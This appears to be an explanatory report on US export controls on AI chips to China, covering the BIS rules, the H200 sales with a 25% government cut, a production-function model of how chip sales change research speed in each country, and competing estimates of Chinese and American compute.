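# Chip export controls, the pace of AI research in China and the United States, and the time it takes to build chip factories

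## AI chips, the US export controls and the question of selling to China

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that bar companies from sending the most powerful AI processors to China without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export rules, introduced the first version to cover all of China in October 2022. It has revised the rules repeatedly since then, mostly to tighten them, though it has recently loosened them for certain chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022), the text of the first rule, states the military aim of limiting China's access to advanced computing for weapons design, intelligence work and surveillance.

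BIS can grant or refuse export licences, so whether to allow sales to China remains a policy choice. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written for members of the US Congress, describes two camps. One wants the controls on advanced chips removed so that American firms stay competitive and Chinese firms come to rely on them. The other argues that sales would meet a need China cannot yet meet itself, and so reduce the American lead.

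### What an accelerator does

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The model behind a chatbot consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters using huge amounts of data, and inference uses the finished model to answer a request. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many thousands of the individual multiplications at once. Nvidia's H200, the main chip in the current dispute, performs close to a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second.

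The chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Memory is often the bottleneck during inference, so a chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can still serve users well.

Developers need thousands of accelerators because a large model is too big for one to store or train. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a developer needs fifteen of them just to hold the model. Training takes far more. Meta reported that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of computing time, added up across Nvidia H100 chips. A single H100 would have needed about 3,500 years, and Meta ran up to 16,000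 at a time. Chips that share a job constantly exchange partial results, so if the links between them are slow, even fast chips spend time waiting for data.

Developers use compute (the computing power available for AI work, counted in chips, operations per second or electrical power) for the final training run, for the experiments that come before it and for serving customers afterwards. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so try more ideas.

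### Who makes one

Nvidia and AMD, both based in California, design most of the accelerators sold on the open market. Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the top designer in China. Nvidia and AMD own no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, so they send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the leading accelerators.

TSMC's lead comes from its process nodes, which are generations of chipmaking technology named in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer nodes. The newest nodes depend on EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines in volume. American and Japanese firms supply much of the other chipmaking equipment.

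SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last step, advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a base with dense, fine wiring. TSMC does most of this packaging too, largely in Taiwan. A shortage at any stage delays the finished product, even if the other stages have spare capacity.

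The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control exports of chips made in Taiwan. The rule can apply to a chip made abroad if its maker used American technology, software or equipment, as every advanced fab does.

### Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines

The October 2022 package combined two policies that newspapers often treat as one. It stops Chinese buyers from getting finished accelerators and Chinese factories from getting the machines to make them.

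BIS drew the machine controls around what a factory produces. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers need a licence to equip a Chinese fab that makes any of these:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface;
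- DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs face a presumption of denial, while BIS decides case by case on applications for multinationals' fabs. The package also barred Americans from helping such fabs in person without a licence.

In October 2023 BIS split the two policies into separate rules, which it issued together. The equipment rule covered more types of machine and extended to 21 more countries under US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS added China-wide controls on HBM, packaging equipment and tools used for both old and new nodes. The US also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to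 align their equipment controls with its own.

Controls on chips affect how much compute Chinese developers have this year, while controls on chipmaking equipment affect how many accelerators Chinese fabs can make several years from now. A government can therefore loosen one and keep the other, as the US did when it allowed H200 sales to China but left the equipment rules in place.

### From the A100 to the H20

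Under the October 2022 rule, BIS required an export licence for any chip that reached both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so the rule was close to a ban in practice.

The controls applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by lowering one. It built the A800 and H800 for China with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, but did not reduce their speed at AI arithmetic. The sales were legal, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

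The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set simpler tests and took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS dropped the link speed test, as the National Law Review explained, and a chip now needed a licence if it crossed either of two limits. The first was total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation; the threshold stayed at 4,800. The second was performance density, roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie explained that without the density limit, buyers could have matched one restricted chip with a larger number of small ones. The rule also covered companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country, wherever they operated.

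Nvidia responded that November with the H20, which had fewer processing cores but kept the fast memory. Nvidia's published speeds give the H20 a TPP of just under 2,400, compared with about 15,800 for the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) similarly estimates that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200. These figures compare only arithmetic speed, so they understate what the H20 can do at inference, where its memory matters more.

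In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 as well, by requiring Nvidia to apply for a licence. It reversed course in July, according to an analysis by David Feith published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

### The H200 and the 25% payment

In December 2025 President Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received a 25% cut, and that AMD, Intel and others would get the same treatment. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, one before the Blackwell chips that American developers were then buying, but it remains well suited to training large models.

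The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how the government collects its share indirectly. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States for testing, incur a 25% import tariff on arrival, and then go on to China. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 exempts the same chips when they are imported for American data centres or most other domestic uses. The legal basis is doubtful because the tariff statute is meant for adjusting imports that threaten national security, the export-control statute forbids fees in connection with a licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. However, few parties have both the standing and the wish to sue, since a seller that won could lose its licence.

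BIS supplied the other half in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fit inside those limits. To qualify, an exporter must certify, with supporting data, that:

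- the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal delivery times;
- production for China will not divert foundry capacity (room on the lines of a contract chipmaker such as TSMC) from chips of a similar or newer node meant for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States;
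- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. Shipments that go straight to China from abroad still face a presumption of denial, so an exporter cannot avoid sending the chips through the United States and paying the tariff there.

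The first two conditions concern displacement, the loss to other buyers when a supplier with a fixed stock of chips sells one to China. BIS wrote the rule on the assumption that an exporter can show that no such loss occurs. This is hard to certify, because an H200 made for China uses wafers, memory and packaging that could have gone into other products, and the exporter controls only part of how they are allocated. BIS says it will check the certificates by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

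Sales were slow to begin after the US allowed them. In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Shipments began later in the year, though BIS had cut the volumes well below what Nvidia and AMD asked for, and Beijing was discouraging purchases.

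### Remote access and Nvidia's halt

Until November 2026, the rules controlled who received a chip much more tightly than who used it. A Chinese company already needed a licence to equip a data centre abroad, but it could rent time on Nvidia's newest chips from a foreign operator without the hardware entering China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

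The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted that trade from 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant compute as a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across linked sites. That equals about 760 H200s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already provide more than this must get a licence within 90 days if they want to continue, or they face future export restrictions. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media.

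The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made at foreign fabs, and it repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

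Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in the same week, although the government had not withdrawn its permission. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's departure, told analysts that the company's forecasts no longer included licensed Hopper sales to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson confirmed the halt and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older chips needed no further restrictions. The January rule still stands, so sales could resume without any change in the law.

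### The question

A chip sold to China adds to Chinese compute as soon as the buyer installs it, which may be within weeks of delivery. The American seller books its profit in the same quarter, after the US government takes its 25%.

Profit from chip sales to China could help pay for more chipmaking capacity and so eventually increase American chip supply. But it takes years to get from a decision to add capacity to the first chips. Nvidia and AMD also own no fabs, so the money would have to reach TSMC, the memory makers and their suppliers, which decide what to build. Until the new capacity is running, a chip sold to a Chinese buyer may be one that an American laboratory wanted.

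The dispute is therefore about research speed, the rate at which a country's developers produce better AI models and methods. The open questions are whether the compute China gains now speeds up its research more than the profit from chip sales speeds up America's, and whether new factories can change the answer soon enough to matter.

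## Theory: how one chip sale changes research speed on each side

To compare what a chip sale does for research in each country, an economist would use a production function, a formula that turns inputs such as people and equipment into a rate of output. A simple one for AI research has two inputs:

R = C^a × L^(1−a)

R is research speed, C is compute, and L is skilled labour (the researchers and engineers who design experiments and write code). The weight of compute, a, is between 0 and 1. If compute grows by 1% and the staff stays the same, research speeds up by about a%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses 0.5 for a as an illustration. At that value, a laboratory with the same staff needs four times the compute to double its research speed.

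In this form, known as Cobb–Douglas, each extra chip adds a little less than the one before it. Each input also makes the others more productive, so a chip is worth more to a laboratory with many good researchers than to one with few.

### One sale, worked through

The numbers below are assumptions, rounded to keep the arithmetic easy:

- compute has a weight of 0.4 in both countries;
- China has 100 units of compute and the United States has 1,000;
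- China buys 30 units for $10 billion and devotes the same share of its compute to research as before;
- the seller keeps 70% of the price after production costs, and then pays 25% of the price to the US government;
- the seller spends a fifth of what remains on research;
- American AI developers spend $50 billion a year on skilled staff.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, accepted the 70% figure in April 2026 when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Jensen Huang*.

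China's compute rises by 30%, which multiplies its research speed by 1.3^0.4, or 1.11. Chinese research runs about 11% faster.

If supply is fixed and American laboratories would otherwise have had all 30 units, US compute falls from 1,000 to 970. American research then slows by about 1.2%, since 0.97^0.4 is 0.988. The same chips are a much bigger share of China's stock than of America's. If the two countries have equally large staffs, China gains more than three times what the United States loses, even in absolute terms.

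The $10 billion leaves $7 billion after production costs and $4.5 billion after the government's share. A fifth of that is $0.9 billion. If it all paid for AI researchers, the American workforce would grow by 1.8% and American research would speed up by about 1.1%. This overstates the gain, because a chipmaker's research goes mostly into chips and their software. The money also pays for only one year of salaries, while the chips work for several years. Spread over four years, the gain is about 0.3% in each year.

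The displacement loss and the profit gain cannot both happen in full. If an American buyer would have taken the same chips at the same price, the seller would have made $7 billion at home, so selling to China leaves it $2.5 billion worse off. Chinese buyers would have to pay a third more to make up the difference. If no American buyer wanted the chips, the whole $4.5 billion from the Chinese sale is extra profit and the United States loses no compute. American research slows on balance once a little over a third of the chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers, even with the generous one-year figure for profit.

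New factories could add supply later. Huang told Patel that suppliers invest because he persuades them there will be demand, and that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts longer than two or three years. If new capacity takes three years, Chinese laboratories gain about four months of work at their old pace in that time, and American ones lose up to thirteen days. Once the capacity opens, 30 extra units would make up the American loss. To restore the original ratio between the two countries, American compute would also have to rise by 30%, which requires ten additional American chips for every chip that went to China, or eleven if the sale displaced an American order.

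Four months overstates China's lasting gain, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given ability, triples each year. It also estimates that this efficiency grows about as fast as research effort. On those figures, a lasting 11% rise in effort leaves Chinese algorithms 11% more efficient than they would have been, a gain of about five weeks of progress. The American loss shrinks in the same proportion, to about four days.

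### What would reverse the result

With these assumptions, the sale helps Chinese research about ten times as much as the profit helps American research. Several changes could reverse that, but each would have to be large.

The most plausible possibility is that China would have had the compute anyway. A buyer of Nvidia chips may cancel an order with Huawei or give up rented capacity abroad, in which case China's total rises by less than 30 units. The American gain of 1.1% would match the Chinese gain only if the sale added less than 3 units, so more than nine-tenths of the imported chips would have to replace compute China could have obtained elsewhere.

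The seller's profit could also speed up American research more than the example assumes, but spending all $4.5 billion of it on researchers' salaries would speed up that research by 5% for one year. To match an 11% gain by hiring, American developers would need 19% more skilled staff, at a cost of about $9.5 billion a year, which is nearly the whole price of the chips.

Chinese buyers might also use the chips for something other than research. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory devotes half of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. If every imported chip served customers and freed no other chip for experiments, Chinese research would not speed up, at least until laboratories spent the extra revenue on research.

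The size of the American stock of compute hardly matters to this comparison. Patel had put China's compute at a tenth of the American level, but Huang told him that the United States has a hundred times the compute of anywhere else. With Huang's ratio, the displacement loss falls from 1.2% to 0.12%, while the gain to China from 30% more compute is still 11%.

### How much weight compute carries

Laboratories' budgets are the most direct evidence on the value of a. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, a laboratory that spends its money well divides it between chips and people so that the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. Each input's share of the budget then equals its weight.

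Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this reasoning to OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They guessed that compute took between 59% and 75% of its research spending and settled on a weight of 0.67, so the 0.4 in the example is on the low side for a leading AI laboratory. Ordinary research relies less on equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending, which leaves a weight of 0.3 for everything else.

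| Weight of compute (a) | Chinese research with 30% more compute | American research with 3% less compute | Extra American staff needed to match China's gain, with no displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% faster | 0.9% slower | 12% |
| 0.4 | 11% faster | 1.2% slower | 19% |
| 0.5 | 14% faster | 1.5% slower | 30% |
| 0.67 | 19% faster | 2.0% slower | 70% |

A higher weight on computing power weakens the case for sales, because the chips speed up Chinese research more and the profit speeds up research less at American laboratories that spend it on staff.

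Budgets may understate the role of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains from new methods, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale, so some of the gains that seem to come from clever research depend on having more chips.

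Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat compute as the only input to new methods. They measure progress by time horizon, the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon. When an appendix adds labour as an input, the growth of time horizon falls by 45% instead of 50%, even though labour gets the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute. Swapping the weights on labour and compute would bring the fall closer to 50%.

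They did not test their compute-only assumption. A bigger training run also gives a better model even with no new ideas, an effect that the two-input formula leaves out but that they did test. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each 1% increase in training compute was associated with a time horizon about 0.45% longer. At that rate, 30% more training compute would lengthen the time horizon of Chinese models by about 13%, on top of any gain from faster research. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two families.

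AI is also taking over some of the work that L stands for. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do. As AI takes on more of these tasks, weight moves from human staff to the chips that run the AI researchers. If AI did all the work, chips would supply both inputs, and 30% more compute would mean 30% more research effort. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments, so it does not give a value for a. However, it suggests that compute weights based on 2022 to 2025 budgets are already too low.

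A single number for a whole country also hides differences between fields. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers and concluded that restricting compute abroad may slow some kinds of research and barely affect others. Compute probably matters most for training large language models.

### How far labour can replace compute

The Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, σ (sigma), is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily people can stand in for chips. It is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and good researchers can work around a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce holds back the other.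 *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also set σ at 1 for compute and scientists, and tested whether its conclusions held with less substitution.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at leading AI laboratories. They used 27 firm-year observations of staff, wages, compute and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing, allowing for fixed differences between firms. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

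In their second version, Whitfill and Wu changed only the measure of compute. They replaced a laboratory's raw compute with the number of close to full-scale experiments it could run, because each such experiment needs more compute as leading models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra staff add nothing without extra experiments.

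Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it, which looks like substitution of computing for labor. But the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew so quickly. Laboratories that spend more on something as it gets more expensive probably cannot replace it. The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models, and if they can, the first result is closer to the truth.

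The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. Staff counts included people in sales and operations, and many of the wage figures came from job adverts and salary websites. Most of their checks left the two estimates far apart, but a different way of calculating computing prices lowered the first from above 1 to 0.89.

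Later work has not resolved the question. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an estimated elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. The same value would make researchers and compute moderate complements, but manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research.

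This matters for export controls because Chinese laboratories cannot buy all the chips they want. Suppose they have half the compute they would choose in a free market, where compute's weight would be 0.4. A 30% increase in compute then speeds up their research by about 9% if σ is 2.58, by 15% if σ is 0.5 and by the full 30% if σ is zero. The effect of the profit on American research also depends on σ. If American laboratories are also short of chips and σ is low, spending the profit on extra staff does little to speed up their research.

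### Patel and Huang on the value of one more chip

In the April 2026 interview, Patel and Huang argued about this kind of small change. Patel, who said he was undecided and playing devil's advocate, rejected the idea that China had to cross some threshold of compute before it became dangerous. He said "any marginal compute is helpful", because a developer with more of it can train a better model and run more copies. Huang replied by asking him to accept that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial". Patel would not accept this if the chips helped build models that could carry out cyberattacks.

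Patel's argument depends on C, China's compute. He worried about which country reaches a given ability first. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, and he argued that an American lead gives companies time to fix such flaws before a Chinese developer has a similar model. When Huang pointed to the number and quality of China's AI researchers, Patel replied that this made compute more of a concern, because compute makes those researchers productive. This is consistent with the formula, in which each extra chip adds more research when L is larger.

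Huang relied mainly on the profit and later-supply terms, and on keeping Nvidia's place in the world's second-largest computing market. Two of his other claims would make the Chinese term smaller. He said that most advances in AI had come from better algorithms, which amounts to a low value of a. He also said that China already had plenty of chips and could use its abundant energy to connect more of its older ones, which would mean that Nvidia's chips add little.

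The second claim is hard to reconcile with the sales Huang wanted. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, asks why customers pay Nvidia such high prices if large numbers of cheap older chips would be enough, and notes that Huang himself described Chinese researchers as limited in compute. On this point, Huang told Patel that Chinese buyers prefer Nvidia because its chips are easier to program. But chips that save engineers' time raise the effective amount of L in the formula, so they still speed up Chinese research.

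Neither Patel nor Huang said much about displacement in this part of the conversation, although Huang had said earlier that Nvidia was short of chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, treated it as central, arguing that while Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each one sold to China is one that America does not get. In that case, the marginal sale Huang described does not add to Nvidia's total sales. Mowshowitz, who owns Nvidia shares, added that sales to China would become easier to defend once Nvidia could meet all Western demand.

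Huang's strongest argument is about the long-term effects of software habits, which the formula and the one-year calculation above leave out. Developers write for Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its programming system, and code tuned for one company's chips takes work to move to another's. Huang said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that many of their models are open for anyone to use. If those developers switch to Huawei, he argued, their models will run best on Huawei chips, and buyers in India, Africa and the Middle East may follow. Nvidia would then lose future sales well beyond China, and Huawei would gain the scale to improve.

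The value of having Chinese developers rely on Nvidia's chips depends on how hard it is for them to switch. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that selling iPhones and Teslas in China did not stop Chinese rivals from taking over those markets. Huang answered that computing platforms are much harder to switch than cars, and that moving a model takes a lot of work. Both can be right, since a leading laboratory can afford engineers to rewrite its software and a small company often cannot. But the leading Chinese laboratories matter most for research speed, and they are best able to use Nvidia's chips now and leave later.

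Even if the habit lasts, it may help only the chipmaker. Hiscott (2025), in *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, contrasts AI chips with 5G networks, where a country that buys Huawei equipment also has to use Huawei software. An AI chip can run anyone's model, so a Chinese developer loyal to CUDA can still use the chip to compete with American developers. Huang's argument bears on research speed only if that loyalty brings in future profit that pays for American research, or slows Huawei enough to leave China with less compute later.

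## How much computing power chip sales would add in China

In the worked example, China had 100 units of compute, the United States had 1,000, and a sale added 30 units to China's total. Whether real sales would add a similar proportion depends on how much compute China already has and how many chips arrive. Analysts estimate both from company accounts, customs records and court cases, and their estimates differ widely.

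### Counting a country's compute

The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so it also counts as one. The slower H20 counts as about 0.15. A full count has four steps:

1. multiply the number of each chip shipped to the country, or made there, by its performance, and add up the results;
2. subtract the chips that owners have retired;
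3. add the chips that smugglers brought in;
4. add the compute that the country's companies rent abroad.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures. Adjusting for performance makes a large difference for China. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before Washington blocked them in April 2025. That was well over a million chips, but their combined computing power equalled that of only about 220,000 H100s.

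Many estimates of total computing power don't subtract retired chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) leaves out retirements because they would change its result by only a small percentage. This is reasonable while the stock of chips is growing so fast. The institute assumes that Nvidia's installed base grows by a factor of 2.3 in a year, and at that rate chips more than four years old make up less than 4% of the total.

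The least certain input is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts this share between 10% and 80%, so the same known cases imply a total eight times larger at 10% than at 80%. Rented compute is nearly as uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque.

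Analysts also disagree about what to include, which explains much of the spread in China's estimated share of the world's compute:

| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* | chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* | compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | about 10% |
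| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | everything Chinese users can reach, including smuggled and rented chips | about an eighth |
| ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) | computing capacity across data centres | about a quarter |

The 10% figure is Epoch's latest, from October 2026, and the same data put the US share at 72%. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show where most of them go. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, adds that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but 10% after adjusting for performance.

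The United States therefore has about seven times as much computing power as China. That is close to the ratio of 10 that Dwarkesh Patel put to Jensen Huang in April, and far below Huang's figure of 100.

The highest estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, which gives the United States 44%. ITIF argues that China has surplus capacity after a surge of data-centre construction, so it does not need the H200 to compete. But slow chips are a poor substitute for accelerators that can train a large model. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to Reuters figures in Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026), which they are unlikely to have done if they already had a surplus of comparable chips.

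### The scenario studies

The most detailed projections come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales. Its first study looked at the B30A, a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. The Trump administration ultimately did not allow exports of the B30A. The Institute for Progress assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American companies' chips not sold to China, and that buyers in allied countries would get the rest.

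The study then varied how many chips went to China and whether supply was elastic, meaning that chipmakers could expand output to meet Chinese demand. The results show how many times more new compute the United States would get than China:

| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| Exports banned, smugglers obtain 4% of US output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
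| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All US chipmakers sell to China on that larger scale | 1.6 | 0.9 (China ahead) |

The 26% figure matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% figure assumes that Chinese companies stockpile chips, as they did with chipmaking equipment in 2024.

The number of chips China gets affects the US advantage much more than whether chip supply can expand. China produces so few chips in the model that almost any inflow greatly changes the ratio of US to Chinese computing power. Smuggling 4% of American output into China cuts the US advantage by nearly two-thirds.

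In December 2025 the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* repeated the exercise for the H200, the Hopper chip that Trump was about to approve. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend the same amount but get only 70% as much compute, because H200s give less training performance per dollar than the newer Blackwell chips. It estimated a US advantage of 21 to 49 times without exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited exports, although the body of the study gives 1.3 as the lower end. Each range depends partly on how much American developers can use the fast 4-bit arithmetic that Blackwell chips offer and Hopper chips lack.

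In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire, a technology policy specialist there, considered exports of three million H200s in 2026, which would roughly restore China's earlier share of Nvidia's revenue. He concluded that they would at least triple the computing power China could add that year. According to the Council's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chinese factories could not produce as much computing power as three million H200s until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

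In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins (2025) cited estimates that American companies would make at least 20 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies in 2025 and at least 50 times as much in 2026. He argued that the number of chips sold mattered far more than which model was sold. In his view, several million H200s could upset the American lead, while a couple of hundred thousand would help the companies that bought them but leave the lead largely intact. Many chips in the smaller sale would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented.

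### Why the studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of China's own output in 2026. The first Institute for Progress study implies about 630,000 H100-equivalents. According to a later Council on Foreign Relations analysis, one million H200s would raise the compute installed in China that year by 250%, which implies 400,000. In January 2026 the Institute for Progress described up to one million chips as about four times what China could make, which implies about 250,000. Three million H200s would much more than triple China's new compute under any of these estimates, so McGuire was cautious in saying "at least".

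The ratios also cover only one year's new chips, while developers use all the chips they have installed. Phillips-Robins quotes the Institute for Progress's ratios as changes in installed compute, but they cover only chips made in 2026.

Epoch's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents inside its borders at the end of 2025. Adding 630,000 from Chinese factories would bring the total to about 2.6 million at the end of 2026. Three million H200s would multiply China's additions for the year by nearly six, but would only about double its year-end total.

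The January 2026 export rule narrowed the range by capping sales of each product to China at half of its US sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) assumed that American customers had bought 85% of about two million H200s, which would allow sales of 850,000 to China, or nearly 900,000 with AMD's chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated about 890,000. Estimates of one million assume more sales to American buyers. The cap therefore ruled out the three-million scenario for H200s shortly after analysts published it.

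### What the government approved and what arrived

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records on 19 November 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which cites a BIS summary of 21 applications dated 11 May 2026. The licences included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

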